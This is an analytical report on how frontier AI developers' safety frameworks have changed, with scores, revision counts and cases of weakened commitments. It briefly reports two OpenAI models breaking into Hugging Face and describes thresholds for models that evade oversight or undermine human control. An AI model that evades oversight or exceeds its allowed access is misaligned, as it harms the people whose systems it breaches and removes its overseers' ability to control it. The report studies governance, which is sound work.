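A voluntary pause differs from the old commitment in how it ends. Under the 2023 design, training could resume once Anthropic met a safety level it had described beforehand, at least for the levels it had defined. In January, outsiders will know that the planned time has passed, but they have no published security or alignment standard for checking whether Anthropic is ready. Some rules may follow, since Anthropic plans in its October Roadmap to produce a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

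## The safety frameworks of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Other developers besides Anthropic have rewritten the promises in their safety frameworks. OpenAI published its first framework, labelled Beta, in December 2023, Google DeepMind published one in May 2024, and Meta and xAI followed in February 2025. The latest versions in Zhu's collection, which runs to September 2026, are OpenAI's version 2 from April 2025, Google DeepMind's version 3.1 and Meta's version 2 from April 2026, and xAI's framework of 30 June 2026. Google DeepMind also lists 3.1 as its newest.

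| Framework | Aim | Decision rule | Technical criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2 | Sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm | Hold back a model with "High" capability until its safeguards are sufficient; stop developing one with "Critical" capability until OpenAI has specified safeguards for it | Test scores that suggest a model has crossed a threshold; examples of safeguards; security practices |
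| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | Bring significant and severe risks to an acceptable level | An internal body must accept the remaining risk before a model that has reached a threshold goes out | Alert thresholds; security levels based on RAND's |
| Meta, version 2 | Keep the risk of catastrophic outcomes moderate or lower | Deploy a high-risk model only with validated mitigations | Threat scenarios and the abilities that would enable them (version 1.1) |
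| xAI, June 2026 | Keep each systemic risk, and the overall risk, acceptable | Compare each risk with acceptance criteria | Qualitative criteria with a safety margin |

The frameworks contain few of the numbers the companies use to assess their models. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both set cut-off scores that trigger closer examination of a model, but neither framework gives them, so either company could change a cut-off without publishing a new version of its framework. Outsiders can mainly compare the policies and the wording of the capability thresholds.

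A revision looks like learning if it corrects a fault that experience or new models have exposed, even if the new text is less strict. If the old text still worked and the change only reduces what the company has to do, the company seems to be loosening its framework.

### OpenAI replaces a ceiling with safeguards

Under the Beta version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI graded models from low to critical risk and said it would not release one that presented more than a "medium risk", as Fortune (2025) reports. Version 2 (2025) has no such limit and allows OpenAI to release a model with High capability once its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Severe harm means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation and the chief executive or a delegate decides. A board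 committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

OpenAI gives a good technical reason for part of this change, which clearly reflects learning from an earlier mistake. It used to rerun its capability tests on the model with safeguards in place, an approach it now calls flawed. A model trained to refuse questions about pathogens will do badly on a biology test, but someone who bypasses the refusals can still get the answers. In version 2, OpenAI measures capability on a variant that almost never refuses, and assesses the safeguards separately.

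The new rule is harder for outsiders to check, though, because it depends on the word "sufficiently" instead of a grade. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promises stronger requirements for what "sufficiently" means in practice, but the framework's appendix on safeguards against misuse only lists possible measures and ways to test them. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online review, calls the structure more sensible than the Beta's but says the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because it generally does not state how much assurance the safeguards must provide.

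OpenAI also changed which risks it tracks. Version 2 covers biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. To qualify, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe and new, and its harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI decided that persuasion did not meet these criteria and now handles it through usage rules, such as a ban on political campaigning with its tools, and by investigating misuse.

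The timing is awkward because recent OpenAI models had already reached medium risk for persuasion, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025), and one grade higher would have put them above the Beta's ceiling. The criteria are sensible, and much of the harm from persuasive models probably builds up slowly. But a model that could talk almost anyone into almost anything would be dangerous by any definition, so OpenAI could have dropped the lower grades and kept the highest. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), published five months later, includes an exploratory threshold for harmful manipulation.

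OpenAI moved several other risks into new "research categories", which it studies but does not tie to capability thresholds. It put nuclear and radiological risks there because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. It also moved long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction, because it thought its understanding of the threat was still immature. That last choice was reasonable in April 2025, but two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, which is a good reason to reconsider it. OpenAI promises to review the framework at least once a year, and OpenAI (2026) still described it in May 2026 as the foundation of its approach.

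OpenAI also weakened two other commitments. According to Stelling and colleagues, the Beta included a dedicated workstream for finding new categories of risk, and none of the 12 frameworks they assessed now commits to a process for this. In the Beta, OpenAI also promised to "continue to enable external research and government access" for model releases. Under version 2, outside parties test a model's capabilities if OpenAI decides the release warrants deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible".

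OpenAI can now release a model without any outside test of its capabilities and still comply with its framework. It gave no reason for this change, and Zhu found that none of the 12 items in its changelog mentions it. The change looks like loosening, because outside testing becomes more useful as models become more dangerous. OpenAI may still invite outside testers as often as before, and version 2 requires regular third-party security audits for models with High capability.

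Zhu counted 42 material changes between the Beta and version 2. Thirty weakened or removed a commitment, ten added a new commitment and two strengthened an existing one. Zhu's rules count a change that partly strengthens and partly weakens a commitment as a weakening, so the actual balance is probably somewhat better.

### Google DeepMind removes a number

The thresholds in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* have changed more than its aim. Version 2.0 (2025) aims to address severe risks from powerful models, and both later versions state this aim in nearly the same words. In version 2.0, a model reached the first threshold for AI research if it "can or has been used" to speed up AI development substantially, "e.g. 2x", from the rates of 2020 to 2024. In version 3.0, the model must already have been used to speed up AI development, and progress must be "substantially accelerating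 from historical rates".

The other edits may matter more than the removal of the figure, which is the most visible change. The old definition covered a model that could double the pace of research, even if no one had yet used it to do so, while the new one applies only after the acceleration has happened.

The baseline can also move now. Suppose AI progressed at 10 units a year from 2020 to 2024, 14 in 2025 and 20 in 2026. Compared with the old baseline of 10, the rate in 2026 has doubled. But if "historical rates" can mean the previous year's rate, it has risen by only 43 per cent, and the company can dispute whether that is substantial.

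Google DeepMind (2025) says it "sharpened" its threshold definitions to identify the threats that need the strictest governance, which is a strange way to describe removing a number and a date range. A better defence would be that nobody can measure the speed of AI research precisely, as Anthropic found when its own figures implied an acceleration of 1.97 against a threshold of 2. But METR could point out how close Anthropic was only because Anthropic's policy contained a number. OpenAI also kept a number in its Critical threshold for self-improvement, which includes a model that produces a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keeps this up for several months. Google DeepMind's change therefore looks like a loosening, though the criterion perhaps needed rewriting anyway.

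Version 3.0 is also less specific elsewhere. Stelling and colleagues found that version 2.0 named three internal councils, while version 3.0 refers to an "appropriate governance function". The wording on updates to a safety case, the argument that a model is safe enough, changed from "will be updated" to "may be updated if deemed necessary". Zhu counted 17 commitments that became weaker or disappeared in this revision, seven that became stronger and eight new ones.

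### Safeguards that depend on competitors

Version 2 of OpenAI's framework allows the company to adjust its safeguards in an area where another developer has released a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI reasons that such a release would limit how much its own safeguards could reduce the risk. It must first rigorously confirm that the release has happened, and it must publicly acknowledge the adjustment. The adjustment must not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and OpenAI's safeguards must remain more protective than the other developer's.

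Suppose, hypothetically, that OpenAI's filter stops 99 of every 100 harmful requests, and a rival releases an equally capable model with a filter that stops only 50. OpenAI's stricter filter then prevents little harm, because anyone OpenAI turns away can use the rival's model. The stricter filter probably also blocks some legitimate biologists. OpenAI could loosen its filter to stop only 60 and plausibly still meet every condition.

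This is a reasonable response to one careless competitor, but it gets worse if several developers reason the same way, because each adjustment makes the next easier to justify. The clause also doesn't require OpenAI to return to 99 if the rival improves its filter or withdraws its model.

Google DeepMind added a similar provision, with fewer conditions, in version 3.0 of its framework. When it decides whether the risk of misuse is acceptable, it can consider whether other public models are similarly capable and have few mitigations, in which case the marginal risk of its own release "is likely low". It does not promise to disclose when it relies on this argument. For the security of model weights, it can be enough to match the level that other developers apply to similar models. A company that only has to match its competitors can lower its standards to those of the least careful one. Google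 DeepMind's reason is that some mitigations have much less social value unless the whole industry adopts them.

Version 1.1 of Meta's framework had a comparable test. Its threshold applied only if a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, so Meta's model might not cross it if another developer's model already had the same dangerous ability.

Such clauses loosen the frameworks, because a competitor's carelessness does not make a model less dangerous. Companies want them because fixed thresholds put the developers that keep to them at a disadvantage. Under OpenAI's version, the company at least tells the public when it uses the clause.

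### What Google DeepMind strengthened in version 3.1

The clearest improvement in version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is its treatment of misalignment. Version 3.0 called its approach to models that might undermine human control "illustrative only" and gave no criteria for acceptable risk. Version 3.1 sets a threshold for stealth and situational awareness, meaning the ability to get around basic oversight and to work out how and where people are using the model. Once a model reaches the threshold, Google DeepMind must periodically assess the remaining risk, including from high-risk uses inside the company, and add safeguards if the risk from internal use is unacceptable.

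That threshold is one of the new "tracked capability levels", which cover significant but less than severe harm. Another covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The recommended security for models that cross the misuse thresholds also rose from level 2 to "2+", which adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. A year earlier, by contrast, Anthropic had narrowed the insider threats its security standard covers.

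Version 3.1 also strengthens the decision rule by deleting the words "for example". In version 3.0, a model that had reached a threshold was acceptable "if, for example", certain conditions were met. Those conditions now read as requirements.

Other edits give the company more freedom. If a model triggers an alert but its capabilities are still far from the critical threshold, the company's response may now include changing the alert threshold. This can be sensible, since an old test may trigger alerts too early. But it also lets the company change a threshold that its own model has just reached, and nobody outside would see the new one.

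Google DeepMind also now says it may wait until a model reaches a threshold to choose specific mitigations, because it cannot always anticipate which ones will be appropriate. Version 2.0 listed preparing mitigation plans "in advance" as a core component of a safety framework. The explanation is honest, but an if-then commitment is worth much less when the company decides what it will do only after the condition is met.

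Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework had a second misalignment level, for models that might undermine human control even while people monitored their outputs. It listed mitigations for that level only as future work, and version 3.1 no longer includes the level. Google DeepMind also used to promise to update the framework at least once a year and now promises to review it. The company's list of changes mentions neither change.

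The revision still mostly reflects lessons learned. Zhu counted ten strengthened commitments, six weakened and 11 new. Google DeepMind's own account clearly identified eight of the ten strengthened commitments and none of the weakened ones. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, also describes the update as an improvement overall, but calls the new governance section thin. In that section, the company says it has clearly defined who is responsible for what, but it names no body or position.

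### Meta: from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations"

Meta renamed its Frontier AI Framework the Advanced AI Scaling Framework when it published version 2 on 7 April 2026. The measure for a high-risk model changed from "Do not release" in version 1.1 to "Deploy with mitigations" in version 2.

The rule changed less than the new label, which sounds like a reversal. Version 1.1 already called for mitigations to reduce a high-risk model to moderate risk, after which Meta could presumably have released it. Version 2 makes this route explicit and adds a condition. If a model crosses the high-risk threshold before mitigation, Meta will not deploy it externally without "strong additional evidence" that the mitigations can withstand attacks and keep the risk moderate or lower.

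OpenAI had made much the same change a year earlier. Both companies replaced a rule about what the model can do with a rule about whether its safeguards work. A permanent ban on every model with dangerous knowledge would become harder to defend as models improve, because the same knowledge helps doctors and security engineers. The added requirement for evidence also suggests that the companies were learning.

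The default is weaker, however. Staff who wanted to launch a product had to argue for an exception under "Do not release", while under "Deploy with mitigations" they have to show that the mitigations are good enough. The difference matters most when the evidence is mixed and a launch date is near. How Meta releases the model also matters, because releasing a model's weights may let people remove the safeguards trained into it, as Google DeepMind notes in its framework. Meta has published the weights of many earlier models, and it would be very hard to show that the mitigations for such a release can withstand attack.

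Meta deserves credit for stating the change plainly in its changelog, although the entry Zhu quotes gives no reason for it. Across the whole revision, Zhu counted 13 strengthened commitments, 11 weakened and 57 new, the largest expansion among the four developers' frameworks.

Meta made an earlier, less visible edit in March 2025, when it replaced the file for version 1.1 without changing the version number. The framework had applied to models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones. The new file dropped the words "match or", so a model that only equalled the frontier no longer fell within the framework's stated scope. Anyone who relied on version numbers would have missed this weakening.

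### xAI removes its dishonesty limit

xAI's framework used to contain the kind of number that the others leave out. In December 2025, its criterion for deploying a system was a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK, a benchmark of whether models lie. xAI also planned to add thresholds based on other benchmarks. In June 2026, it replaced this criterion with a general statement that it applies acceptance criteria, with a margin of safety, to each systemic risk and to the overall risk.

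The old limit was lenient, since a model that lied in 49 of every 100 test cases would have met it. xAI had good reason to replace it, because a test of honesty is weak evidence of whether a model can help with a cyberattack. But anyone with access to the model and the benchmark could have checked whether xAI had kept to the old limit, and no one can do that with an unspecified margin. xAI loosened its framework by removing the only number that Zhu identifies as a condition for deployment. It would have shown learning if it had set a stricter limit, or several limits for different risks.

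xAI has not explained the change, and Zhu found no published account of any earlier revision either. The new text talks about "systemic risk" and acceptance criteria in much the same terms as the EU Code of Practice, so xAI may have rewritten it with the Code in mind. The Code does not prevent a developer from stating numbers, though.

xAI's draft framework from February 2025, which included specific capability thresholds, is an earlier example of the same pattern. According to Stelling and colleagues, Grok 4, which xAI released in July, exceeded the draft's thresholds on cybersecurity tests, and the final framework of August no longer contained them. xAI did not break a rule that was in force, because the thresholds were only a draft, but they did not affect Grok 4's release.

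In the August text, xAI also dropped a commitment to let outside experts test its safeguards. It kept only the option of giving qualified outsiders or government agencies unredacted versions of its publications. xAI had promised in the draft to notify law enforcement "immediately" in certain cases, but the final version says only that it "may" do so.

### How SaferAI scored the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues did their assessment at SaferAI, which studies AI risk management. They compared 12 companies' frameworks with practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, using 65 criteria in four equally weighted groups. One criterion is whether a framework states the maximum risk the company will accept, for example as a number of deaths or an amount of economic damage. They scored each criterion from 0 per cent, for no mention, to 100 per cent, for an exemplary commitment, and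 gave "we may consider" a lower score than "we will". One researcher first scored three of the groups and another scored the fourth, then two colleagues reviewed all the scores.

The totals ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent.

| | Overall | Identifying risks | Analysing and evaluating risks | Treating risks | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
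| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| Meta | 21% | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% |
| xAI | 16% | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% |
| Median of all 12 | 18% | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% |
| Best score on every criterion combined | 54% | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% |

Stelling and colleagues scored what the frameworks commit to, not how safe the companies are, so a careless company with a detailed document could score above a careful one with a vague document. They also checked whether a commitment was present, not whether it was well designed, so a developer could get a good mark for a capability threshold that is far too high. Their benchmark is deliberately demanding, which partly explains why the highest score was only about a third of the maximum.

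The ranking depends partly on this choice of what to measure. Meta scored slightly higher than Google DeepMind because its framework describes threat scenarios in more detail and makes firmer commitments to monitor models after release. AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that also counts other safety practices, gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5 per cent. SaferAI had helped to write the framework of G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, which came third with 24 per cent. Three of the assessment's authors had co-written the risk management framework that supplied the criteria. They published their reasoning for every score, so outsiders can check for bias, but only by going through 780 separate judgements.

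The scores are also out of date. They apply to Anthropic's policy before the company withdrew its promise to pause, and to the frameworks of Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI before their 2026 revisions. Of the five developers in the table, only OpenAI still had the same main framework in September 2026.

The most useful result is probably that a company copying the best existing commitment on every criterion would score 54 per cent, three times the median (bottom row of the table). The gap is widest in governance, where banks and nuclear operators have long used risk committees and internal audits. Seven of the 12 companies, including OpenAI and Meta, scored zero on internal audit, although introducing one requires no new science. Analysing risks is harder, because nobody yet has a reliable way to estimate the probability of catastrophe from a model's test results.

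## Which commitments weaken first

SaferAI's scores describe each framework at one moment, so they cannot show which promises survive a revision. Zhu's *Silent Revision* (September 2026) follows individual promises from one version of a framework to the next.

### Tracing individual commitments

Zhu collected every public version of 12 developers' frameworks, 43 files in all, including some that a company had replaced without changing the version number. He added nine related documents, such as Anthropic's compliance framework, and whatever each developer had published about its revisions. Seven developers had at least two labelled versions, which made 19 pairs of consecutive versions. He traced 12 in full.

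Zhu counted any statement in which a developer binds itself to a practice as a commitment, whether the wording was as strong as "must" or as weak as "may". He treated a plain description, such as "we test every model", as a firm commitment. For each commitment in the earlier version, he looked for its counterpart in the later one and recorded whether the developer had retained, strengthened, weakened, removed or relocated it. A relocated commitment appears only in another document or as a recommendation. He also listed new commitments, which brought the total to 710 entries.

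Only material changes count, meaning those that alter what the commitment covers, its threshold or trigger, who acts, how firm the wording is, what the developer discloses, or what follows from a result. Suppose a developer promises that it "will test every new model for biological risk". Replacing "will" with "aims to" is material, but replacing "test" with "evaluate" is not. If the developer instead promises that outside biologists will test every major new model, the commitment becomes stronger because outsiders do the testing, but narrower because it covers only major models. Zhu counts such mixed changes as weakenings.

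### Three weakenings for every strengthening

Zhu found that 306 earlier commitments changed materially. Of these, 230 (75 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from 70 to 80) became weaker, disappeared or moved elsewhere.

| Revision | Months between versions | Earlier commitments | Weakened, removed or relocated | Strengthened | New |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 13 | 73 | 47 (64%) | 10 | 22 |
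| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 9 | 69 | 56 (81%) | 4 | 26 |
| OpenAI, Beta to 2 | 16 | 41 | 30 (73%) | 2 | 10 |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 8 | 33 | 17 (52%) | 7 | 8 |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 7 | 39 | 6 (15%) | 10 | 11 |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 14 | 49 | 11 (22%) | 13 | 57 |
| Microsoft, 2025 to 2026 | 12 | 40 | 9 (23%) | 4 | 8 |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 25 | 17 | 11 (65%) | 4 | 9 |
| xAI, two drafts of February 2025 | Under 1 | 42 | 1 (2%) | 0 | 0 |
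| xAI, February to August 2025 | 6 | 42 | 17 (40%) | 10 | 7 |
| xAI, August to December 2025 | 4 | 43 | 1 (2%) | 3 | 5 |
| xAI, December 2025 to June 2026 | 6 | 48 | 24 (50%) | 10 | 10 |

(The rows add up to 307 changed commitments instead of 306, because Zhu's tables differ by one for Google DeepMind's version 3.0.)

The 75 per cent figure leaves out commitments that stayed the same. Of the 536 earlier commitments in the table, developers weakened 43 per cent, left the same share materially unchanged and strengthened 14 per cent.

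The time between versions explains little of the variation. Meta waited 14 months and weakened 22 per cent of its commitments, while Anthropic waited nine and weakened 81 per cent. Whether the company tidied its framework or rewrote it matters more. The table includes only two Anthropic revisions, both among its largest rewrites. Zhu separately traced the small revision from 3.0 to 3.1 and found that Anthropic had weakened four of 61 commitments, or 7 per cent. The study therefore probably overstates how much a typical Anthropic revision weakens the company's commitments. Without Anthropic, the overall share of weakenings falls from 75 to 67 per cent.

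Mixed changes also inflate the figure, but it stays above half either way. It falls to 70 per cent if all 54 are left out, and to 58 per cent if they are all counted as strengthenings.

A developer could object more forcefully that the figure excludes the 173 new commitments. Adding them to the strengthenings gives 250 changes towards stricter frameworks, compared with 230 towards looser ones. The objection is fair if the question is whether frameworks have grown. But in a simple count, a promise to publish a changelog counts as much as a promise to hold back a dangerous model, and a third of the new commitments come from Meta alone. The study is better evidence about what happens to promises companies have already made.

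Most weakened commitments stay in place in a softer or narrower form. This was true of 148 of the 187 weakenings in the eight revisions for which the developer gave some explanation. Another 31 were removals and eight were relocations. Someone who checked only whether a framework still covered a topic would miss about four-fifths of the weakenings.

### Changes that the developer's account does not identify

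Zhu then asked whether a person who read only the developer's own account of a revision would learn about each change. He divided the material changes, *M*, into three groups. The account identifies an announced change and the direction in which it moved. For a partly announced change (*P*), it mentions the commitment, or the group to which the commitment belongs, but not what happened to it. It does not mention a silent change (*S*) at all. He defines two versions of the silent revision rate:

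- strict rate = (*S* + *P*) ÷ *M*
- lenient rate = *S* ÷ *M*

OpenAI, for example, made 42 material changes in version 2. It announced 18 of them in the changelog, partly announced 14 and omitted ten. The strict rate, which counts partly announced changes as unannounced, is (10 + 14) ÷ 42, or 57 per cent, and the lenient rate is 10 ÷ 42, or 24 per cent.

xAI published no accounts of its revisions, which leaves eight pairs with 392 material changes. The strict rate for these is 64 per cent (interval 59 to 69) and the lenient rate 30 per cent (26 to 35). The difference consists of entries like Microsoft's, which told readers that the company was "adjusting" how often it reviewed its framework but not that it had doubled the interval.

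These rates depend on how finely the coder divides a text. If a changelog describes one theme and the coder splits it into three commitments, two more changes may count as silent. Counting by section instead of by commitment gives rates of 49 per cent on the strict reading and 20 per cent on the lenient one.

Developers' accounts were less informative about weakenings than about strengthenings. On the strict reading, they failed to identify 70 per cent of weakenings and 52 per cent of strengthenings. On the lenient reading, the figures were 33 and 30 per cent. Companies mentioned the subject of a weakened commitment about as often as that of a strengthened one, but were less likely to make the direction of the change clear. The strict failure rate was higher for weakenings in seven of the eight revisions. If direction made no difference, that would happen by chance only about 3.5 per cent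 of the time, although some revisions contain only two or four strengthenings.

The pattern misleads readers whether or not anyone meant to hide anything. Zhu does not infer that anyone did, since the people who write a changelog may care most about the new measures.

Longer accounts were not reliably more complete. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 was more than 14,000 words long and identified 28 of 86 changes, while Google DeepMind's account of version 3.1 was 358 words long and identified 14 of 27. Accounts with more separate entries tended to leave less out, but eight revisions are too few to measure this well. Narrative announcements had a strict rate of 70 per cent and itemised changelogs 61 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

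### Counts by category

| Subject of the commitment | Material changes | Not identified (strict) |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 86 | 78% |
| Triggers and thresholds | 69 | 60% |
| Mitigation | 69 | 71% |
| Test methods | 65 | 72% |
| What follows from a test result | 60 | 53% |
| Disclosure | 47 | 69% |
| Security | 34 | 55% |
| Scope of testing | 30 | 46% |
| Outside involvement | 20 | 59% |

The middle column gives the number of changes, not the rate, so it doesn't show which commitments decay fastest. The numbers include strengthened and new commitments, and they depend on how many commitments of each kind the frameworks contained. If there were 200 commitments on governance and 25 on outside involvement (invented figures), the 86 governance changes would affect at most 43 per cent of the governance commitments, while the 20 changes on outside involvement could affect up to 80 per cent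 of the commitments in that category. Zhu draws no conclusions from differences between the categories and has no category for statements of purpose.

### How far to trust the coding

Zhu was the only human coder, and he also wrote the coding rules and the hypothesis. A Claude model did the first pass and repeated it three times, and Zhu re-examined the 249 entries on which any repeat disagreed with his codes. Two other Claude models then coded a sample of 50. They agreed closely with him on whether a change was material and on its direction. Agreement on whether the developer had announced the change was only about 0.6, below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

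The checks lowered the lenient rate from 53 to 30 per cent, but the strict rate only from 67 to 64 and the share of changes that were weakenings only from 77 to 75. The finding that most changes are weakenings is therefore fairly solid, but another careful coder could arrive at a quite different lenient rate. Using Anthropic's models to judge Anthropic's policy may also raise concerns about bias, but the models did not obviously favour the company, since version 3.0 of its policy has the highest share of weakened commitments in the study.

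### When text and practice diverge

A company can also weaken a commitment without revising it. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher describes several cases collected by the watchdog group The Midas Project. In August 2025, xAI adopted its limit on dishonesty. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9 per cent, above the limit, and argued that the limit did not apply to coding models. In February 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity without clearly applying the safeguards against misalignment that its framework appeared to require. OpenAI called the framework's wording ambiguous. Two outside critics, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, disagreed, and nobody had the authority to settle the question before release.

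NIST has not kept its promise to update its Playbook regularly, but this is a milder example because the wording of the promise still stands. In all of these cases, comparing the texts at the time would have shown no change.

A company can also act more strictly than its weakened policy suggests. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had Critical ability in cybersecurity. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements and slowed the model's development, as its framework required. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* classified the model as Critical, the first the company had placed at that level. OpenAI judged that with the right tools Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without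 a person guiding each step.

This is the best recent evidence that an if-then commitment can still restrain a leading developer, though the framework may not be the only cause. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites the break-in at Hugging Face alongside Astra's test results, so a recent and embarrassing incident gave the company another reason to be careful. OpenAI also decides for itself when the safeguards are good enough.

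### The ranking

The table below ranks six kinds of commitment by how soon they lost force, using all the cases, from NIST's framework to xAI's. It separates obsolescence from weakening because they are different problems.

| Kind of commitment | Obsolescence | Weakening | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Named tests | Within 4 to 18 months | Companies usually replace them instead | Better models |
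| 2. Numerical limits on ability or compute | Gradual for compute limits | After 8 to 13 months in safety frameworks | Better models, poor measurement |
| 3. Review intervals | As progress speeds up | After 12 to 25 months | Cost of frequent reviews |
| 4. Promises to stop | Only if the threshold behind them fails | After 14 to 29 months | Cost and rivals |
| 5. Duties to report | Slow | Some weakened, but many are new | Cost, confidentiality |
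| 6. Statements of purpose | Very slow | Rare; 29 months for Anthropic's | Rivals, politics |

The months are approximate, because changes only become visible when a company publishes a new version. OpenAI withdrew its ceiling on risk and its promise of outside access on the same day, 16 months after making both, so we can't tell from its framework which was more fragile. Anthropic's policy is more useful because it has so many versions. The company replaced its prespecified tests, numerical buffer and three-month interval after 13 months, narrowed its security standard after 20, and withdrew its general promise to pause, along with the principle behind it, after 29. This order is close to the one in the table, but it comes from only one company.

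Ranks two to four could easily change places with a few more cases. The top and bottom of the table are more secure.

### Tests and numbers

METR's enlarged set of tasks needed a warning about its upper range after four months, while SWE-bench Verified lasted 18 months before OpenAI advised against using it. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), a broader survey of 60 language-model benchmarks, suggests that these cases are typical. It found saturation in 29 of them, and older benchmarks were more likely to be saturated.

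They call a benchmark saturated when its scores no longer reliably separate the best models and those models are near the highest score anyone has reached. Their index compares the gap between the first and fifth models with the statistical uncertainty in that gap:

index = exp(−*R*²), where *R* = gap ÷ standard error

For a benchmark with 10,000 questions, the index uses the square root, 100, as the effective number of questions, so that very large benchmarks do not look artificially precise. If the best model scores 90 per cent and the fifth 88, the standard error is about 4.4 points, *R* is 0.45 and the index is about 0.8, which counts as high. If the fifth scores 80 instead, *R* is 2 and the index falls to 0.02.

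A safety test can fail sooner than this index would suggest. Suppose a developer treats any biology score above 60 per cent as a warning. Once every new model scores between 70 and 95, the benchmark still ranks the models well, but all of them trigger the warning. Akhtar and colleagues also found that benchmarks curated by experts lasted longer, whereas keeping the test data private made little difference. Only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, however, so this is thin evidence against private tests as a remedy.

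Numerical rules last much longer when they don't measure what a model can do. The AI Act's rule that two people must verify a biometric match has not become outdated as models have improved, and neither has a 15-day deadline for reporting incidents. By contrast, Google DeepMind's "2x" threshold for faster AI research lasted eight months, and xAI's limit on dishonesty lasted ten. The compute limit of 10^26 operations has not changed since 2023, but it has become less strict.

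Faster progress also makes long review intervals riskier, but developers lengthened them. Anthropic and Microsoft did so, as did Naver, which dropped its goal of evaluating systems every quarter, or sooner if performance had increased sixfold, according to the texts Zhu compares. Frequent reviews take up staff time, but none of these companies had evidence that its models were changing more slowly.

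### Promises to stop

Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause. This shows that other readers see the same pattern as Zhu, but it is not independent confirmation because the institute's reviewers read much the same documents. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Meta nevertheless rose from sixth to fourth in the index. The reviewers may have given Meta credit for its many new commitments.

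Promises to stop often lose force in stages. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic's first policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". Version 2 kept the promise to pause but widened this exception into its escape clause about careless competitors. It also let Anthropic use interim measures that gave the same level of assurance while it finished the required safeguards. Zhu counts this second change as a weakening that Anthropic's account did not identify.

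Williams and Freund worried less than others when the promise ended in 2026, partly because they already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. Anthropic did pause nine months later, although no rule required it, so a company's written rules are an uncertain guide to its behaviour.

### What lasts

Reporting duties have mostly grown, because companies have replaced stricter promises with them and legislators have preferred them to minimum safeguards. Anthropic, for example, replaced stricter promises with its Risk Reports. Most of these duties are less than two years old, so it is too early to call them durable. Voluntary commitments to let outsiders see or test a model have already weakened at OpenAI and xAI, and Anthropic has restricted which employees receive its full Risk Reports.

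Statements of purpose require so little that companies kept signing new ones while they loosened more specific promises. In September 2026, six companies joined the White House's self-regulatory plan, which also calls for independent audits and internal controls, as Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. In December, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and others accepted ten principles for "human-centred" AI that grew out of a meeting with King Charles III, according to LaCasse in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. Most such statements will probably still be in force, unchanged, in five years, because hardly any model could clearly violate them.

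### Why commitments lose force

Better models are enough to explain why named tests fail, and the remedy is to write new tests. Poor measurement, by contrast, makes a rule hard to apply from the start. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) argues that many thresholds do not specify whether a model must help a novice or an expert, so the same model might pass or fail depending on which one the testers assume. Developers can make an unworkable threshold more precise, as Anthropic did with its definition of automated AI research, or remove the number, as Google DeepMind did. Poor measurement therefore explains why a company rewrites a threshold, but not why it chooses a looser one.

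Cost explains more of the direction of these changes. Gallagher recalls that Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient, because investors and suppliers of computing power would not tolerate long delays. This prediction fits what happened to the promises to stop, but it fits less well with the safeguards Anthropic had already built against biological weapons. Those also cost money, yet Williams and Freund note that version 3.0 did not lower them and mainly weakened promises of stronger measures in the future. A company has less reason to remove a filter it has already paid for and adapted to than to avoid building a new one.

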